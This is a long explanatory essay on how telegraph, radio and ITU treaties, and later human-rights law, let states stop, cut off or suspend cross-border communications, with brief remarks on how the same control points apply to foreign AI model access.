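# Treaty rules on state control of cross-border communications, from the telegraph to AI model outputs

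## What telecommunication treaties allow states to block

Since the mid-nineteenth century, governments have made treaties about messages that cross their borders. These treaties cover how networks connect, how operators charge, which radio frequencies each country may use and, in a few short clauses, when a government may block a message. The most important of them today is the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states. Its clauses on blocking descend from the telegraph conventions that began in 1865, but they also apply to telephone calls and internet traffic, because the Constitution defines telecommunication to include signs, writing, images and sounds of any nature, sent by wire, radio or optical cable. Much the same questions come up when someone in one country sends a request to an artificial intelligence (AI) model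 running in another, and governments have been trying to answer them in telegraph, radio and satellite treaties for more than 150 years.

In Article 33 of the ITU's Constitution, member states "recognize the right of the public to correspond" through the international service, but in Article 34 they reserve the right to stop a private telegram, or cut off any other private communication, that appears dangerous, illegal or indecent. The Constitution contains no test for reconciling the two articles, and it doesn't define how dangerous or indecent a communication must be. Each state decides for itself under its own law.

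### Articles 33 to 37 in plain words

The right in Article 33 covers only "public correspondence", which the annex to the Constitution defines as any telecommunication that offices and stations must accept for transmission because they are open to the public. Services, charges and safeguards must be the same for all users in each category of correspondence, with no priority or preference. The word "correspond" fits a telephone call or a message to a named person abroad better than it fits reading a foreign website, and the text leaves open whether the right covers such reading.

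Article 34 covers stoppage, which is when a state blocks an individual message or connection because of its content or the danger it is said to pose. It treats telegrams differently from other telecommunications.

A state may stop all or part of a private telegram that "may appear dangerous" to its security, or that seems to break its laws or offend against public order or decency. It must act in accordance with its national law and immediately tell the office of origin. An obligation to tell the office of origin or other states that a government has blocked something is called a notification duty. A sender who learns that a message never arrived can reword it, try another route or complain. The state may withhold notice only when the notice itself may appear dangerous to its security, which will rarely be the case for a telegram stopped for indecency.

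The grounds strongly favour the state. A message need only "appear" dangerous. The state can also stop messages that break its own laws, so a parliament widens the power every time it bans something new. The article does not require the government to show that it had to stop the message, or that a milder step would have failed.

For all other private telecommunications, the second paragraph of Article 34 repeats the four grounds and the reference to national law, but it uses the verb "cut off" and does not require the state to notify anyone. When nearly all cross-border messages were telegrams, the duty to notify covered nearly everything, but it now applies to a service that hardly anybody uses. Extending the duty to email would be a stretch, because a telegram has an office of origin that can receive the notice and pass it on to the sender, and email has no close equivalent. The argument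 for extending it would rely on the annex, which loosely defines telegraphy as telecommunication whose content is meant to be recorded on arrival as a graphic document, and allows for storage and later use.

Both paragraphs of Article 34 apply only to private traffic. They give states no power to stop government telecommunications, which include messages from heads of state, ministers, military commanders, diplomats and the UN Secretary-General.

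Article 35 lets a state suspend an international service entirely, or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic. The state needs no grounds, and it may suspend outgoing traffic, incoming traffic or traffic passing through between two other countries for as long as it likes. It must immediately notify every other member state through the ITU's Secretary-General, and this time the notice requirement has no security exception.

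The wider power carries the stricter duty to give notice, so it matters which article covers a particular block. If a government orders its operators to block one foreign news site, that looks like a cut-off under Article 34, which does not require notice to other states. If it orders them to block every foreign messaging application, the order could equally be described as a cut-off or as the suspension of a kind of correspondence, and a suspension requires notice to all other members. The Constitution does not define the boundary between the two, so a government that wants to avoid giving notice can describe a very broad block as many separate cut-offs.

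Suspension is also hard to reconcile with other articles. Under Article 38, member states undertake to secure the channels needed for "rapid and uninterrupted exchange" of international telecommunications. Under Article 40, services must give absolute priority to communications about safety of life and to exceptionally urgent epidemic messages from the World Health Organization. Article 35 contains no exception for either kind of message. A lawyer could argue that a state suspending its service must still let emergency traffic through, and this seems the better reading, but the drafters did not make that requirement explicit.

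Under Article 36, member states accept no responsibility towards users of international services, "particularly as regards claims for damages". A business that loses a contract because a government stopped its message has no claim under the treaty and would have to seek one under national law.

In Article 37, states agree to take all possible measures to keep international correspondence secret, so far as the system in use allows, but they reserve the right to give it to their competent authorities to apply national law or carry out other treaties. This exception makes it practical to stop messages, because an official who must judge whether a message offends decency has to read it first or have someone at the telegraph company read it.

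### The ITU and its rules

The ITU began with the first International Telegraph Convention in 1865. According to the ITU's history of its treaties, states signed a separate radiotelegraph convention in 1906 and merged the two systems in Madrid in 1932, when the organisation took its present name. For decades afterwards, each plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest body, where all member states meet, replaced the convention with a new one that every state had to ratify. Delegates at Nice in 1989 tried to end this by putting the lasting provisions into a Constitution, but fewer than the required 55 states ratified it. A second version, adopted in Geneva in 1992, took effect on 1 July 1994, and later conferences have only amended it.

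The International Telecommunication Union now has four binding instruments. Its Constitution sets the basic rules, including those on blocking. Its Convention sets the organisation's working rules and its arbitration procedure. The International Telecommunication Regulations cover services between countries, and the Radio Regulations cover frequencies and satellite orbits. If these instruments conflict, the Constitution prevails over the Convention, and the Convention prevails over the regulations. A conference that revised the regulations therefore could not take away states' power to stop messages, because that power is in the Constitution.

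These rules place no direct duties on private companies. Article 6 requires each state to follow the rules in the offices and stations it runs, and to impose them on the operators it authorises if those operators offer international services or can interfere with other countries' radio.

States can change the regulations more easily than the Constitution. A state that signs a revision of the regulations without objecting applies it provisionally from the day it takes effect, and is treated as having agreed to it if it then does nothing for thirty-six months. An amendment to the Constitution needs the votes of two-thirds of the accredited delegations with a vote, and takes effect only among the states that ratify it, which many are slow to do. A draft paper by the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional organisation of governments, gave provisional figures for February 2010: 186 states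 had ratified the 1992 texts, 91 the 1998 amendments and 27 the 2006 amendments. More states have presumably ratified since, but the 1998 amendments changed all of Articles 33 to 37, so members may still not all be under the same version of the clauses on blocking.

There seems to be little appetite for rewriting the ITU's Constitution and Convention. Before the most recent plenipotentiary conference, held in Doha in November 2026, the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked for no change to any part of either, arguing that the texts were clear and flexible enough and that governments could steer the ITU faster by revising resolutions. Another proposal on the ITU's website also asked for no change to the Convention, describing it as "sufficiently stable and coherent". Of the 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU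 Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, a news report published the day after the conference closed. Only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the conference amended the Constitution. Any amendment would take effect only after ratification, so the 2023 edition of the basic texts, which the ITU (2026) gave delegations as their starting point for Doha, is still the law.

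A state that ignores its duty to notify faces little risk of penalty. Article 39 commits members to inform one another about infringements, but the ITU has no sanctions for them. It does have a sanction for unpaid dues, and a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote. Under Article 56, states may settle disputes by negotiation, through diplomats or by any other method they agree on. If they adopt none of these, either side "may have recourse to arbitration". Under the Convention's arbitration procedure, as reproduced by the Nepal Law Commission, the arbitrators' decision is final and binding. Each side pays for its own case, and the two split the remaining costs equally.

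Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have joined a separate Optional Protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol on the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes Relating to the Constitution* page lists 64 states for which the protocol is in force, about a third of the membership, including Britain, Canada and Japan. India, Brazil and Cuba signed in 1992 but have not ratified, and the United States, China, Russia and Iran are not listed. As of 2013, no state had used the protocol. Partly because there are no rulings, the meaning of much in these articles, such as the line between a cut-off and a suspension, still depends on how one reads the text.

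### Where a state can act

A government can block an incoming communication at several points between sender and receiver. These points differ in what the government must control and in how much else it blocks.

Blocking individual messages is the most precise form of control. A state can stop one telegram without stopping the rest, but someone has to read the traffic to find it. Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it, largely removes this option, leaving the censor to allow or block the whole connection.

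A government can shut down a service without reading the messages it carries. It orders the operators of the country's international links to block a route, an application or all traffic, and they comply because they need its permission to operate. This also blocks harmless traffic, including traffic the country's economy needs.

A state can control telecommunication equipment on its own territory, whatever traffic it carries. The preamble to the ITU Constitution fully recognises each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunication, and states use that right to license telephone exchanges, cable landing points, ground stations and sometimes the receivers in people's homes. How well this works depends on how easily inspectors can find the equipment, so it is more effective for telephone exchanges than for small radios.

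Foreign broadcasts do not pass through a domestic exchange, so a state that wants to block them has to interfere with the signal itself. Jamming, the deliberate transmission of radio noise to make another signal unreceivable, is the only blocking method that conflicts with a prohibition in the ITU Constitution. Article 45 bars stations from causing harmful interference to the radio services of other members. Harmful interference includes anything that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service. But the article protects only services that comply with the Radio Regulations, so a jamming state can argue that the broadcaster broke the rules first. Article 48 also leaves states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, though these must avoid harmful interference so far as possible.

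The sender is usually in another country, so the receiving state needs that country's government to stop a communication at its source. It can try to secure this help in advance through an origin-state duty, which obliges the state from which a communication is sent to prevent certain content from leaving its territory. Article 47 of the ITU Constitution is a small example. Members agree to prevent the transmission of false or deceptive distress signals and to help one another find the stations responsible. So many governments could agree to this probably because hardly any of them has an interest in fake distress calls. Agreement on political speech is harder because governments' interests in it differ.

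Access to foreign AI models passes through these same points of control, whether or not an AI output (the text, image, sound or action a model produces in response to a request) counts as a telecommunication under the ITU's definition. Cross-border model access, the use of a model that someone runs or supplies from another country, takes roughly three forms. Most people use a hosted service, a website or app that sends requests to the company's computers and returns the outputs. A business can connect its own product to a foreign model through a programming interface, which lets one program call on another, and its customers may never learn whose model they are using. A user can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers fixed in training) its maker has published, and run it on a machine in their own country. With a hosted service or a programming interface, a government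 can try to filter the messages, block the service, regulate the companies and computers on its territory, or press the foreign developer to make the model decline certain requests (known as a refusal). Controlling the signal matters mainly when the user connects by satellite. Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, there may be no message to stop at the border and no service to suspend, so the government has to focus on the hardware inside the country or on whoever published the model.

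## The telegraph treaties, 1850 to 1932

The first European governments to build telegraphs wanted them for their own messages and were slow to let anyone else use them. A French law of 1837 punished people who sent signals from place to place without permission. A law of November 1850 opened the state's network to the public, but clerks had to establish who each sender was, and the telegraph director could refuse a message in the interest of public order or morality. Officials in the receiving town could also hold back a message after it arrived. The revolutions of 1848 were only two years past, and ministers had good reason to worry that conspirators would use the telegraph.

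Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony connected their networks in 1850 and founded the Austro-German Telegraph Union that July, with common rules and a shared tariff, although Austria and Prussia came close to war that autumn. Trade was a major reason, since a line that ended at the frontier was of limited use to the merchants whose fees helped pay for it. Such a line was also of limited use to a ministry that wanted to reach its ambassador abroad. Where neighbours had not joined their wires, a clerk had to write out each message and hand it to a clerk from the other side, as French and Baden employees did in a shared office at Strasbourg.

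The telegraph was also easier to police than the post. Letters travelled sealed, but a clerk had to read a telegram to send it. Governments ran the telegraph offices on both sides of most continental frontiers, so when two networks were connected, officials of both states could read the messages that crossed. A government that feared conspiracy therefore lost little control by connecting its network, provided it kept the power to refuse messages.

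### Paris, 1865

By 1858 the states of western Europe had made similar agreements, including one at Bern, and France then proposed a single treaty to replace them. Twenty states signed it in Paris on 17 May 1865. The French text, reproduced in the ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)*, has 63 articles, mostly about tariffs, opening hours and delivery. Article 4 recognises the right of "all persons" to correspond by the international telegraphs. The states promise to keep correspondence secret in Article 5 and accept no liability for the service in Article 6. Article 19 lets a state stop a telegram, and Article 20 lets it suspend the service.

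Telegraph officials did most of the drafting, in sixteen meetings between 4 March and 11 April 1865. Their chairman, the Viscount de Vougy, who ran the French lines, told them at the outset that only tariffs could cause real disagreement. The minutes, which the ITU has also scanned, mostly support this for the articles on blocking. The delegates adopted the right to correspond, secrecy and non-liability at the first meeting "without observations". They adopted stoppage and suspension at the third, again with no recorded debate, and both articles entered the treaty exactly as the French had drafted them. Notes in the draft trace all five articles to the Bern convention. The delegates argued much longer about whether offices should have to send express messengers to people who lived beyond the telegraph lines.

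A Spanish delegate, de Hakar, questioned how far secrecy should extend, suggesting that a government could not refuse to show an ambassador telegrams between the ambassador's own nationals if the request rested on security. Jagerschmidt, of the French foreign ministry, replied that such matters did not belong in an international convention and that the principle of secrecy should stay intact. De Hakar dropped the point. The treaty therefore promised secrecy with no exception for governments, although a clause fourteen articles later could work only if officials read telegrams.

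Ten years later, at St Petersburg, governments cut the convention to 21 articles, moved the detail into regulations and renumbered the articles on blocking.

| Subject | Paris, 1865 | St Petersburg, 1875 | ITU Constitution today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to correspond | Art. 4, "all persons" | Art. 1, "all persons" | Art. 33, "the public" |
| Secrecy | Art. 5, no exception | Art. 2, no exception | Art. 37, exception for competent authorities |
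| No state liability | Art. 6 | Art. 3 | Art. 36 |
| Stoppage | Art. 19, sender told at once | Art. 7, notice left to the regulations | Art. 34, office of origin told unless the notice itself appears dangerous |
| Suspension | Art. 20, all other parties told | Art. 8, all other parties told | Art. 35, all members told through the ITU |

The grounds for stoppage have barely changed in 160 years. In 1865 a state could stop a private telegram that "would appear" dangerous to its security, or that was contrary to its laws, to public order or to *bonnes mœurs*, literally good morals. The present list has the same four grounds in the same order, and the modern article adds only the reference to national law. Alfred Brasher, a British telegraph official, used the present English word, "decency", for *bonnes mœurs* in an 1872 translation that appears in the ITU's *The International Telegraph Convention*.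 The suspension clause no longer includes the phrase "if it judges it necessary", which it kept until at least 1875.

The notification duty has changed much more. Under the 1865 treaty, a government that stopped a telegram had to warn the sender immediately. Under the text agreed at Vienna in 1868, also in the ITU archive, the notice went instead to the administration in charge of the office of origin. In 1875 the duty moved to Article XL of the regulations, which also covered word counts and Morse signals, while the power to stop messages stayed in the convention. The regulations had the same legal force as the convention, but telegraph administrations could amend them by common agreement without a new treaty.

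### One telegram through three countries

In 1876, a telegram from Antwerp to Warsaw, then in the Russian Empire, could pass through Germany. Belgium, Germany and Russia had all signed the St Petersburg convention, and the regulations in the ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Saint-Pétersbourg et Règlement et tarifs y annexés (1875)* covered the whole route.

The clerk in Antwerp may ask the merchant to prove who they are, and reads the message to count the words. Belgium can stop the telegram there. Germany can stop it in transit, because the regulations give the power of control to intermediate offices as well as those at either end. A German official can apply German law to the telegram even if the merchant and the agent have no connection with Germany and it is lawful in Belgium and Russia. Russia can stop it on arrival. The merchant can complain only to the central administration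 of the state that stopped the telegram, whose decision is final.

If Germany stops the telegram, it must immediately tell the Belgian administration. Neither the convention nor the regulations require the Belgians to tell the merchant, or anyone to tell the agent in Warsaw. The merchant should find out anyway, because Belgium has to refund the charge. Germany bears the cost of the refund because it stopped the telegram. The refund covers only the price of the telegram, not a cargo lost because the order never arrived.

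The rule on refunds changes if Germany has suspended a whole category of telegrams, such as private telegrams in code. From the day the Belgian administration receives notice of the suspension, Belgium pays the refund for any such telegram that Germany stops. A state therefore saved money by giving notice promptly, and the notified state had a reason to refuse the telegram at the counter instead of charging for one that could not arrive.

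Government telegrams were exempt from stoppage, as they are now, and had priority over private ones. But every office on the route could still see the text. States had to give notice only when they stopped a message, so a government could read a telegram, copy it and send it on without having to report it.

### Messages that clerks could not read

An official cannot judge whether a telegram offends public order if it is written in five-figure cipher groups. Governments had always used cipher for their own telegrams, and in 1865 they had to decide whether to let the public do so too. De Vougy told the delegates that public cipher would be useful and "in no way dangerous". The French draft was more cautious and would have allowed only numerals, with no groups of letters or ordinary words mixed in. The Danish delegate regretted this limit, and the Belgians thought it too strict. The meeting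 unanimously adopted a Belgian amendment that allowed letters or numerals, as long as the address and signature were in plain language. The Spanish delegates had already warned that they could not commit their government on the question.

The treaty that governments finally signed contains a compromise. Under Article 9, people could exchange private telegrams in cipher only between states that both admitted them, but a state that admitted none still had to let them pass through its territory. The St Petersburg convention keeps this rule in Article 6 and adds that a state may refuse coded transit traffic only by suspending the service under Article 8. It is unclear whether a transit state could instead stop a telegram under Article 7 by claiming that a page of unreadable figures "appears" dangerous, since suspension is the only exception in Article 6. The better reading is that a state could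 not stop a telegram in transit merely because it was in cipher, or the duty to carry such telegrams would mean nothing.

The 1865 rules also required the sender of a ciphered telegram to register it, which doubled the price. The office of destination then sent back a complete copy, with the time of delivery and the name of the person who took it. Accuracy was presumably the main reason, since one wrong figure can ruin a cipher, but the procedure also left a record of who had received a secret message. By 1875 the sender had to pay extra only for a full repetition of the telegram, at half the normal charge.

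From 1872, governments also counted a message as secret if it used words with a prearranged meaning that the telegraph offices could not understand. Merchants used printed code books in which one word stood for a whole phrase, mostly to save on fees. A state that banned private secret language could therefore refuse an ordinary commercial order. The 1875 regulations exempted codes made of plain words from the compulsory repetition required for figures. They also let administrations outside Europe refuse telegrams in secret letters.

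Stoppage and suspension therefore served different purposes. Stoppage worked on messages that an official could read. To block coded messages, a government had to suspend the whole category, which was lawful only if it notified every other party.

### Britain's cables and American absence

Britain and the United States had the world's most important telegraph companies, but neither country signed the 1865 treaty. *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), an article in the ITU's *Telecommunication Journal*, records that England alone had not been invited to the negotiations. Mansouri (2023), in *Money, magic, and machines*, a history of the ITU and the liberalisation of telecommunications, attributes the two countries' absence to private ownership of their telegraph networks. The Union's members were governments that ran their own telegraphs, and they promised only to impose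 the treaty's rules "as far as possible" on companies to which they had granted concessions.

Mansouri dates Britain's entry to 1868, when he says it nationalised its domestic telegraph, and says it wanted to represent its interests in India. That date seems too early for Britain itself. The currency table agreed at Vienna in 1868 has a rate for British India but none for Britain. Parliament authorised the purchase of the inland companies that year, but the Post Office took over the lines only in 1870. By 1875 the table included Britain, at ten pence to the franc, but the British delegate at St Petersburg lacked the authority to sign. An ITU account describes a separate act of accession covering England, Gibraltar and India.

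The ocean cables remained privately owned. British firms owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine cables in the early 1890s, and Mansouri describes them as a cartel. The Union adapted by letting companies accede to the convention from 1868 and attend meetings without a vote from the Rome conference of 1871–72. So Britain had obligations as a member state while British companies carried much of the traffic that other members depended on. A French or German merchant telegraphing a customer overseas often had to use a British cable station, where the British government could apply the transit rules to the message.

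The United States stayed outside the telegraph convention until the 1930s. Its government did not operate the lines, and treaty rules on tariffs and service would have bound private companies that did not want them. Americans could still telegraph Europe from 1866, over private companies' cables and under private contracts. But because the United States was outside the convention, it had no treaty right to be notified when a European state stopped an American telegram, and European states had no such right against the United States.

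### Two wars

Neither the Paris convention nor the St Petersburg convention mentions war. A state at war did not need a special exception, because it could suspend service for an indefinite period whenever it thought fit.

During the South African War, which began in October 1899, Britain banned private telegrams in code and cipher to the region, required plain language and placed censors on the cable routes, including at Aden, through which the eastern line to Africa passed. Article 8 allowed a state to ban one kind of correspondence over certain routes in this way. The ban was hard on neutral traders who had nothing to do with the Boers, because they could no longer use their code books and had to pay for every word in full. French politicians also objected that traffic to the French colony of Madagascar depended on British lines, and they used the episode to argue for a French cable network.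 They had no grounds under the treaty to challenge the ban itself, so building another route was the practical answer.

The First World War brought the same measures on a far larger scale. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. The 1884 convention protecting submarine cables left belligerents free to do this. Governments on both sides ended private telegraph service with enemy countries and censored the remaining traffic. Britain at first banned private codes, then let merchants use a short list of published code books. This was a sensible solution because censors could look up the codes, and merchants lost secrecy but still saved most of the money that coding had saved them by shortening messages.

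Censorship depended little on the treaties, as the example of the United States shows. President Wilson ordered censorship of the cables on 28 April 1917, three weeks after the country entered the war. He did not need an international convention to reserve this power, because the United States had made no promises to other countries about telegrams.

States could also gain more from reading messages than from stopping them. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. One copy of the message travelled over an American diplomatic route that ran through London, where British codebreakers read it. The St Petersburg convention barred telegraph offices from stopping state telegrams, but it reserved that status for the messages of contracting governments, so an American diplomatic telegram didn't strictly qualify.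 Britain let the telegram through by choice and arranged for the American government to learn its contents. No treaty required Britain to tell Germany that it had read the message.

According to the ITU's *Learn More*, governments did not revise the St Petersburg convention between 1875 and 1932. Its broad suspension clause probably helped it survive the First World War, because governments that had cut off their neighbours for four years could restore service afterwards without first settling who had broken the treaty.

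In 1932, governments meeting in Madrid replaced the convention with a new one that merged the telegraph and radio treaties. It put the duty to give notice of stopped telegrams back into the treaty, with the security exception that it still has. It also extended the blocking power to private telephone calls, with no duty to notify, and added the exception to secrecy for a state's own authorities, which Jagerschmidt had preferred to leave unsaid in 1865. The United States joined in 1934, according to Mansouri, who connects its membership with a new category for recognised private operating companies. It stayed out of the telegraph and telephone regulations until 1973.

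### Was the power to block the price of connection?

One account of these treaties is that governments were willing to sign a promise that everyone could telegraph only because they had also kept the power to block any telegram. The Paris minutes give this some support. The delegates readily stated reservations on other points. Spain hesitated over cipher, Russia refused express messengers, and the Ottoman Empire kept its Asian lines out of its initial agreement. None of them objected to the clauses on stoppage or suspension, which suggests that those clauses already gave governments what they wanted.

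But the minutes' silence does not show what governments would have done without the clauses. No conference seems to have tried to agree a telegraph treaty without them, and they were already in the Bern convention before the Paris delegates met. The American case counts against the strongest version of the claim, since companies connected the United States with Europe without a treaty promise or a reserved power. Where state monopolies ran the telegraphs on both sides, governments did have to agree terms, but they had many other reasons to do so. Mansouri argues that the European states wanted above all to entrench their monopolies, and quotes a description of the Union as an "international cartel of national telegraph agencies". On that view, the fees were the main attraction, and the power to block messages removed a possible objection.

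The promise placed real, if small, burdens on a state that joined. It had to carry strangers' telegrams on the same terms as everyone else's, including coded ones in transit that its own telegraph offices would have refused. It also had to refund the telegrams it stopped and tell other governments about suspensions. The treaty also gave each government its neighbours' advance agreement that it could stop their telegrams, which its own laws could not provide. France could already refuse a telegram under French law in 1850, and after 1865 it had this agreement as well.

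Individuals had almost no way to enforce the right to correspond, even from the start, which supports the opposing view that the states' reserved powers made it empty. The state that stopped a telegram judged its own case, there was no outside appeal, and no government accepted liability. Millions of people were subject to censorship from 1914 to 1918 and had no remedy under the treaties.

In peacetime the right probably did more than its critics allow, because a clerk was supposed to accept a foreigner's telegram unless a superior had a reason to refuse it. A state that refused one lost the fee and had to send a notice and a refund. The treaties gave governments no reason to publish how many private telegrams they stopped in ordinary years. Governments reported suspensions to every other party, but individual stoppages only to the administration of origin. The record is therefore fullest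 for wars, when the right was worth least, and thin for the long periods of peace, when most people used it.

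## Radio and the duty of the sending state, 1903 to 1966

A radio signal could reach listeners in another country without passing through an office that could refuse it. In the early 1920s, broadcasting stations began operating across Europe on whatever wavelengths they chose. Inventing Europe's *Chaos in the airwaves* describes how their programmes crossed borders unhindered and sometimes made political quarrels worse, for example on the German–Polish border. To stop a broadcast, a receiving government had to jam the signal or get help from the government of the country where the transmitter stood.

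The first radio treaty dealt with a different problem, a company that refused to carry messages.

### The duty to exchange messages

Early radio was mainly a way for ships to send telegrams to shore. The dominant firm, Britain's Marconi company, equipped ships and built coast stations to serve them, but normally refused to exchange messages with ships that used a rival's equipment. Other governments feared that Marconi would gain a monopoly and that Britain would dominate radio as it already dominated submarine cables. According to Akarinohon's *1906 international convention held in Berlin, Germany*, an encyclopedia article, the company objected that competing systems all infringed its patents and that their users would be "freeloading" on stations it had built at great expense.

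At a preliminary conference in Berlin in 1903, the delegations of Germany, Austria, Hungary, France, Spain, Russia and the United States proposed that coast stations must accept ships' telegrams whatever system the ship used (Early Radio History, *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903*, 1903). The conference papers, which the ITU has scanned, also contain a proposal to enforce such rules through licences, so that nobody could run a coast station without accepting the rules.

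The full conference met in Berlin in October 1906, and delegates of 27 countries signed a convention on 3 November. Article 3 bound coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system each used. Britain and Italy had contracts with Marconi that forbade this. *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), a report by one of the American delegates, describes how the conference kept both countries in the agreement. A government could exempt some of its coast stations if it opened others in the same region that served everyone. Eighteen countries declared at once that they would not use this exemption. Italy signed on condition that it need not ratify until its Marconi contracts ran out or it could negotiate an earlier date.

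The Americans also wanted to require ships to exchange messages with one another, and for a time no other delegation supported them. The chief British delegate said that Britain "would fight us tooth and nail", then offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property at sea. The Americans refused the compromise and won the vote almost unanimously. To let Britain sign the main convention, the conference put the duty in a separate agreement, which 21 countries signed but Britain, Italy and Japan did not. The London convention of 1912 (UK Treaty Series, 1913) included the duty between ships in the main treaty.

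The drafters anticipated that a company might avoid the duty by building equipment that could not communicate with other companies' equipment. To avoid holding back scientific progress, they allowed incompatible systems, but only where the incompatibility came from the nature of the system and not from devices added solely to prevent communication. Article 39 of the ITU's Convention still contains a version of the whole rule.

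The Berlin convention created an early but narrow treaty obligation to give access. Private operators could no longer refuse a message because of the sender's equipment, but governments could still censor messages they disliked, because Article 17 applied the stoppage and suspension clauses of the 1875 telegraph convention to radio.

### What the sending state had to prevent

Stopping messages made sense for ships' telegrams, which arrived at a coast station under some government's control, but broadcasts went straight to people's homes. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, therefore tried placing a duty on the sending state.

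The League had first tried to persuade newspapers. Nordenstreng and Seppä (1986), in *The League of Nations and the Mass Media*, trace the effort to 1925, when the Chilean delegate proposed enlisting the world's press in the cause of peace. Hungary's delegate, Apponyi, warned that a similar plan he had sponsored in 1900 had failed because newspapers were protective of their freedom. In 1927 a League conference of press experts only asked newspapers and agencies to keep false news out themselves, and even that resolution drew two votes against. In 1931 Sweden proposed that governments should try, as far as their laws permitted, to suppress propaganda meant to prevent the peaceful settlement of a crisis. The committee dropped the proposal because national press laws differed too much.

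Radio was easier to regulate by treaty because governments ran many of the stations and licensed the others, so they could promise other governments what those stations would not transmit. In September 1931 the League's Assembly asked for a study of broadcasting and international relations, and on 23 September 1936 a conference in Geneva adopted the League's *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936). Its first four articles set out the main duties.

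| Article | Broadcast | Duty of the state where the station is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incites people in any territory to acts against the internal order or security of a party's territory, and so damages international understanding | Prohibit it, and stop it without delay |
| 2 | Incites war against another party, or acts likely to lead to war | Ensure that stations do not transmit it |
| 3 | Contains incorrect statements likely to harm international understanding | Prohibit and stop it if those responsible knew or ought to have known; have it corrected as soon as possible even if the error came to light later |
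| 4 | Gives information about international relations | Ensure, especially in a crisis, that those responsible have verified it |

Under Article 5, each state also agreed to supply others, on request, with material about its own civilisation and way of life for their stations to use. Article 6 required governments to carry out these duties by issuing instructions to state broadcasters and writing suitable clauses into the charters or licences of independent and private ones. A government therefore could not excuse itself because the offending station was private. Baade (2018), in *Fake News and International Law*, considers this one of the convention's main advantages over the general rule against intervening in another country's affairs, which requires a victim state to show that the foreign government directed or controlled the broadcaster. Even heavy government funding is not enough to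 prove this.

Even an accurate report of a massacre could breach Article 1 if it was of a kind to incite listeners to revolt. Article 3, by contrast, covers only false statements. Viscount Cranborne, who had signed for Britain, told Parliament that Articles 3 and 4 left the right of propaganda alone and only prohibited "falsehoods on questions of fact" (Hansard, 1937). Foreign-language broadcasts also remained lawful. Baade likewise reads Article 3 as limited to falsehoods, because the drafters took "incorrectness" to mean allegations inconsistent with the truth.

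Much damaging propaganda contains no false statements. Baade applies the convention to a case from January 2016, when Russian state-funded media covered the disappearance of a Russian-German girl in Berlin. They reported her relatives' claim that foreigners had abducted her, and later the police statement that nobody had. The coverage framed the case as a sign that refugees had made German cities unsafe, and it helped bring hundreds of protesters onto the streets. Baade concludes that it was misleading but not false, so Article 3 would not have applied even if Germany had been a party.

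The convention had stronger rules on disputes than the telegraph treaties. If diplomacy failed and the parties had no other procedure, Article 7 let either side take the case, without the other's consent, to the Permanent Court of International Justice, or to an arbitral tribunal if they had not all accepted the court's statute. But a broadcast could do harm long before a court ruled. When they signed, Belgium and the Soviet Union declared that the convention did not affect any right they already had to act on their own, Belgium by jamming and the Soviet Union by reciprocal measures. Spain, where civil war had begun two months earlier, reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda "by all possible means" if the procedure did not work immediately.

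### The countries that stayed out

Twenty-eight states signed, and the convention took effect on 2 April 1938. Two days earlier the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that neither Germany nor Italy had signed (Hansard, 1938). Japan did not sign either. The Italian delegation had been prominent in the Geneva discussions until it was withdrawn shortly before the signing, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The United States was cooperative but would not join because of its constitutional protection of speech. The Soviet Union signed but did not ratify the treaty for 46 years.

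Baade counts 22 states that did join, including Britain, France, India and Australia. Critics at the time objected that the countries likely to ratify would not have broadcast such material anyway. They seem to have been largely right, since German and Soviet propaganda had prompted the negotiations and neither country was bound. The duties applied only between parties, so Britain gained no protection from German broadcasts, though it remained free to answer them. Grandin (1939) wrote in *The Political Use of the Radio* that broadcasting often served "to incite hatred throughout the world".

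No state has ever invoked the convention, so nobody knows how a court would have interpreted it. The record supports only the conclusion that a ban on hostile broadcasts did not attract the governments making them. It does not show whether Article 6 would have worked against a private station in a country that had joined.

### From reserved powers to reasons

After the Second World War, governments turned to the rights of the listener. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948, gives everyone the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "through any media and regardless of frontiers". This wording covers someone listening to a foreign station, which the right to "correspond" in the telegraph treaties does not clearly cover. However, the Declaration is not a treaty, and Article 29 allows limits set by law to protect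 other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in December 1966 and in force since 1976, binds the states that have joined it. Article 19 repeats the right, and its paragraph 3 allows a state to restrict it only if the restriction meets three conditions.

- **Law.** The restriction must be "provided by law". The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, explained in its General Comment No. 34 (2011) that the law must be public, precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
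- **Aim.** The restriction must serve the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. The list is closed.
- **Necessity.** The restriction must be necessary for that aim. According to the Committee, the state has to identify the specific threat, show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

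A government may want to keep out a foreign station's report that a minister has taken bribes. The ITU's clause on cutting off communications lets it block the report simply because the report breaks a domestic law against insulting ministers, and no outside body reviews the decision. Under Article 19(3), the government can cite that law and say it is protecting the minister's reputation, but it must also explain why a published denial or a libel suit would not be enough. A ban on the whole station over one report would probably fail this test.

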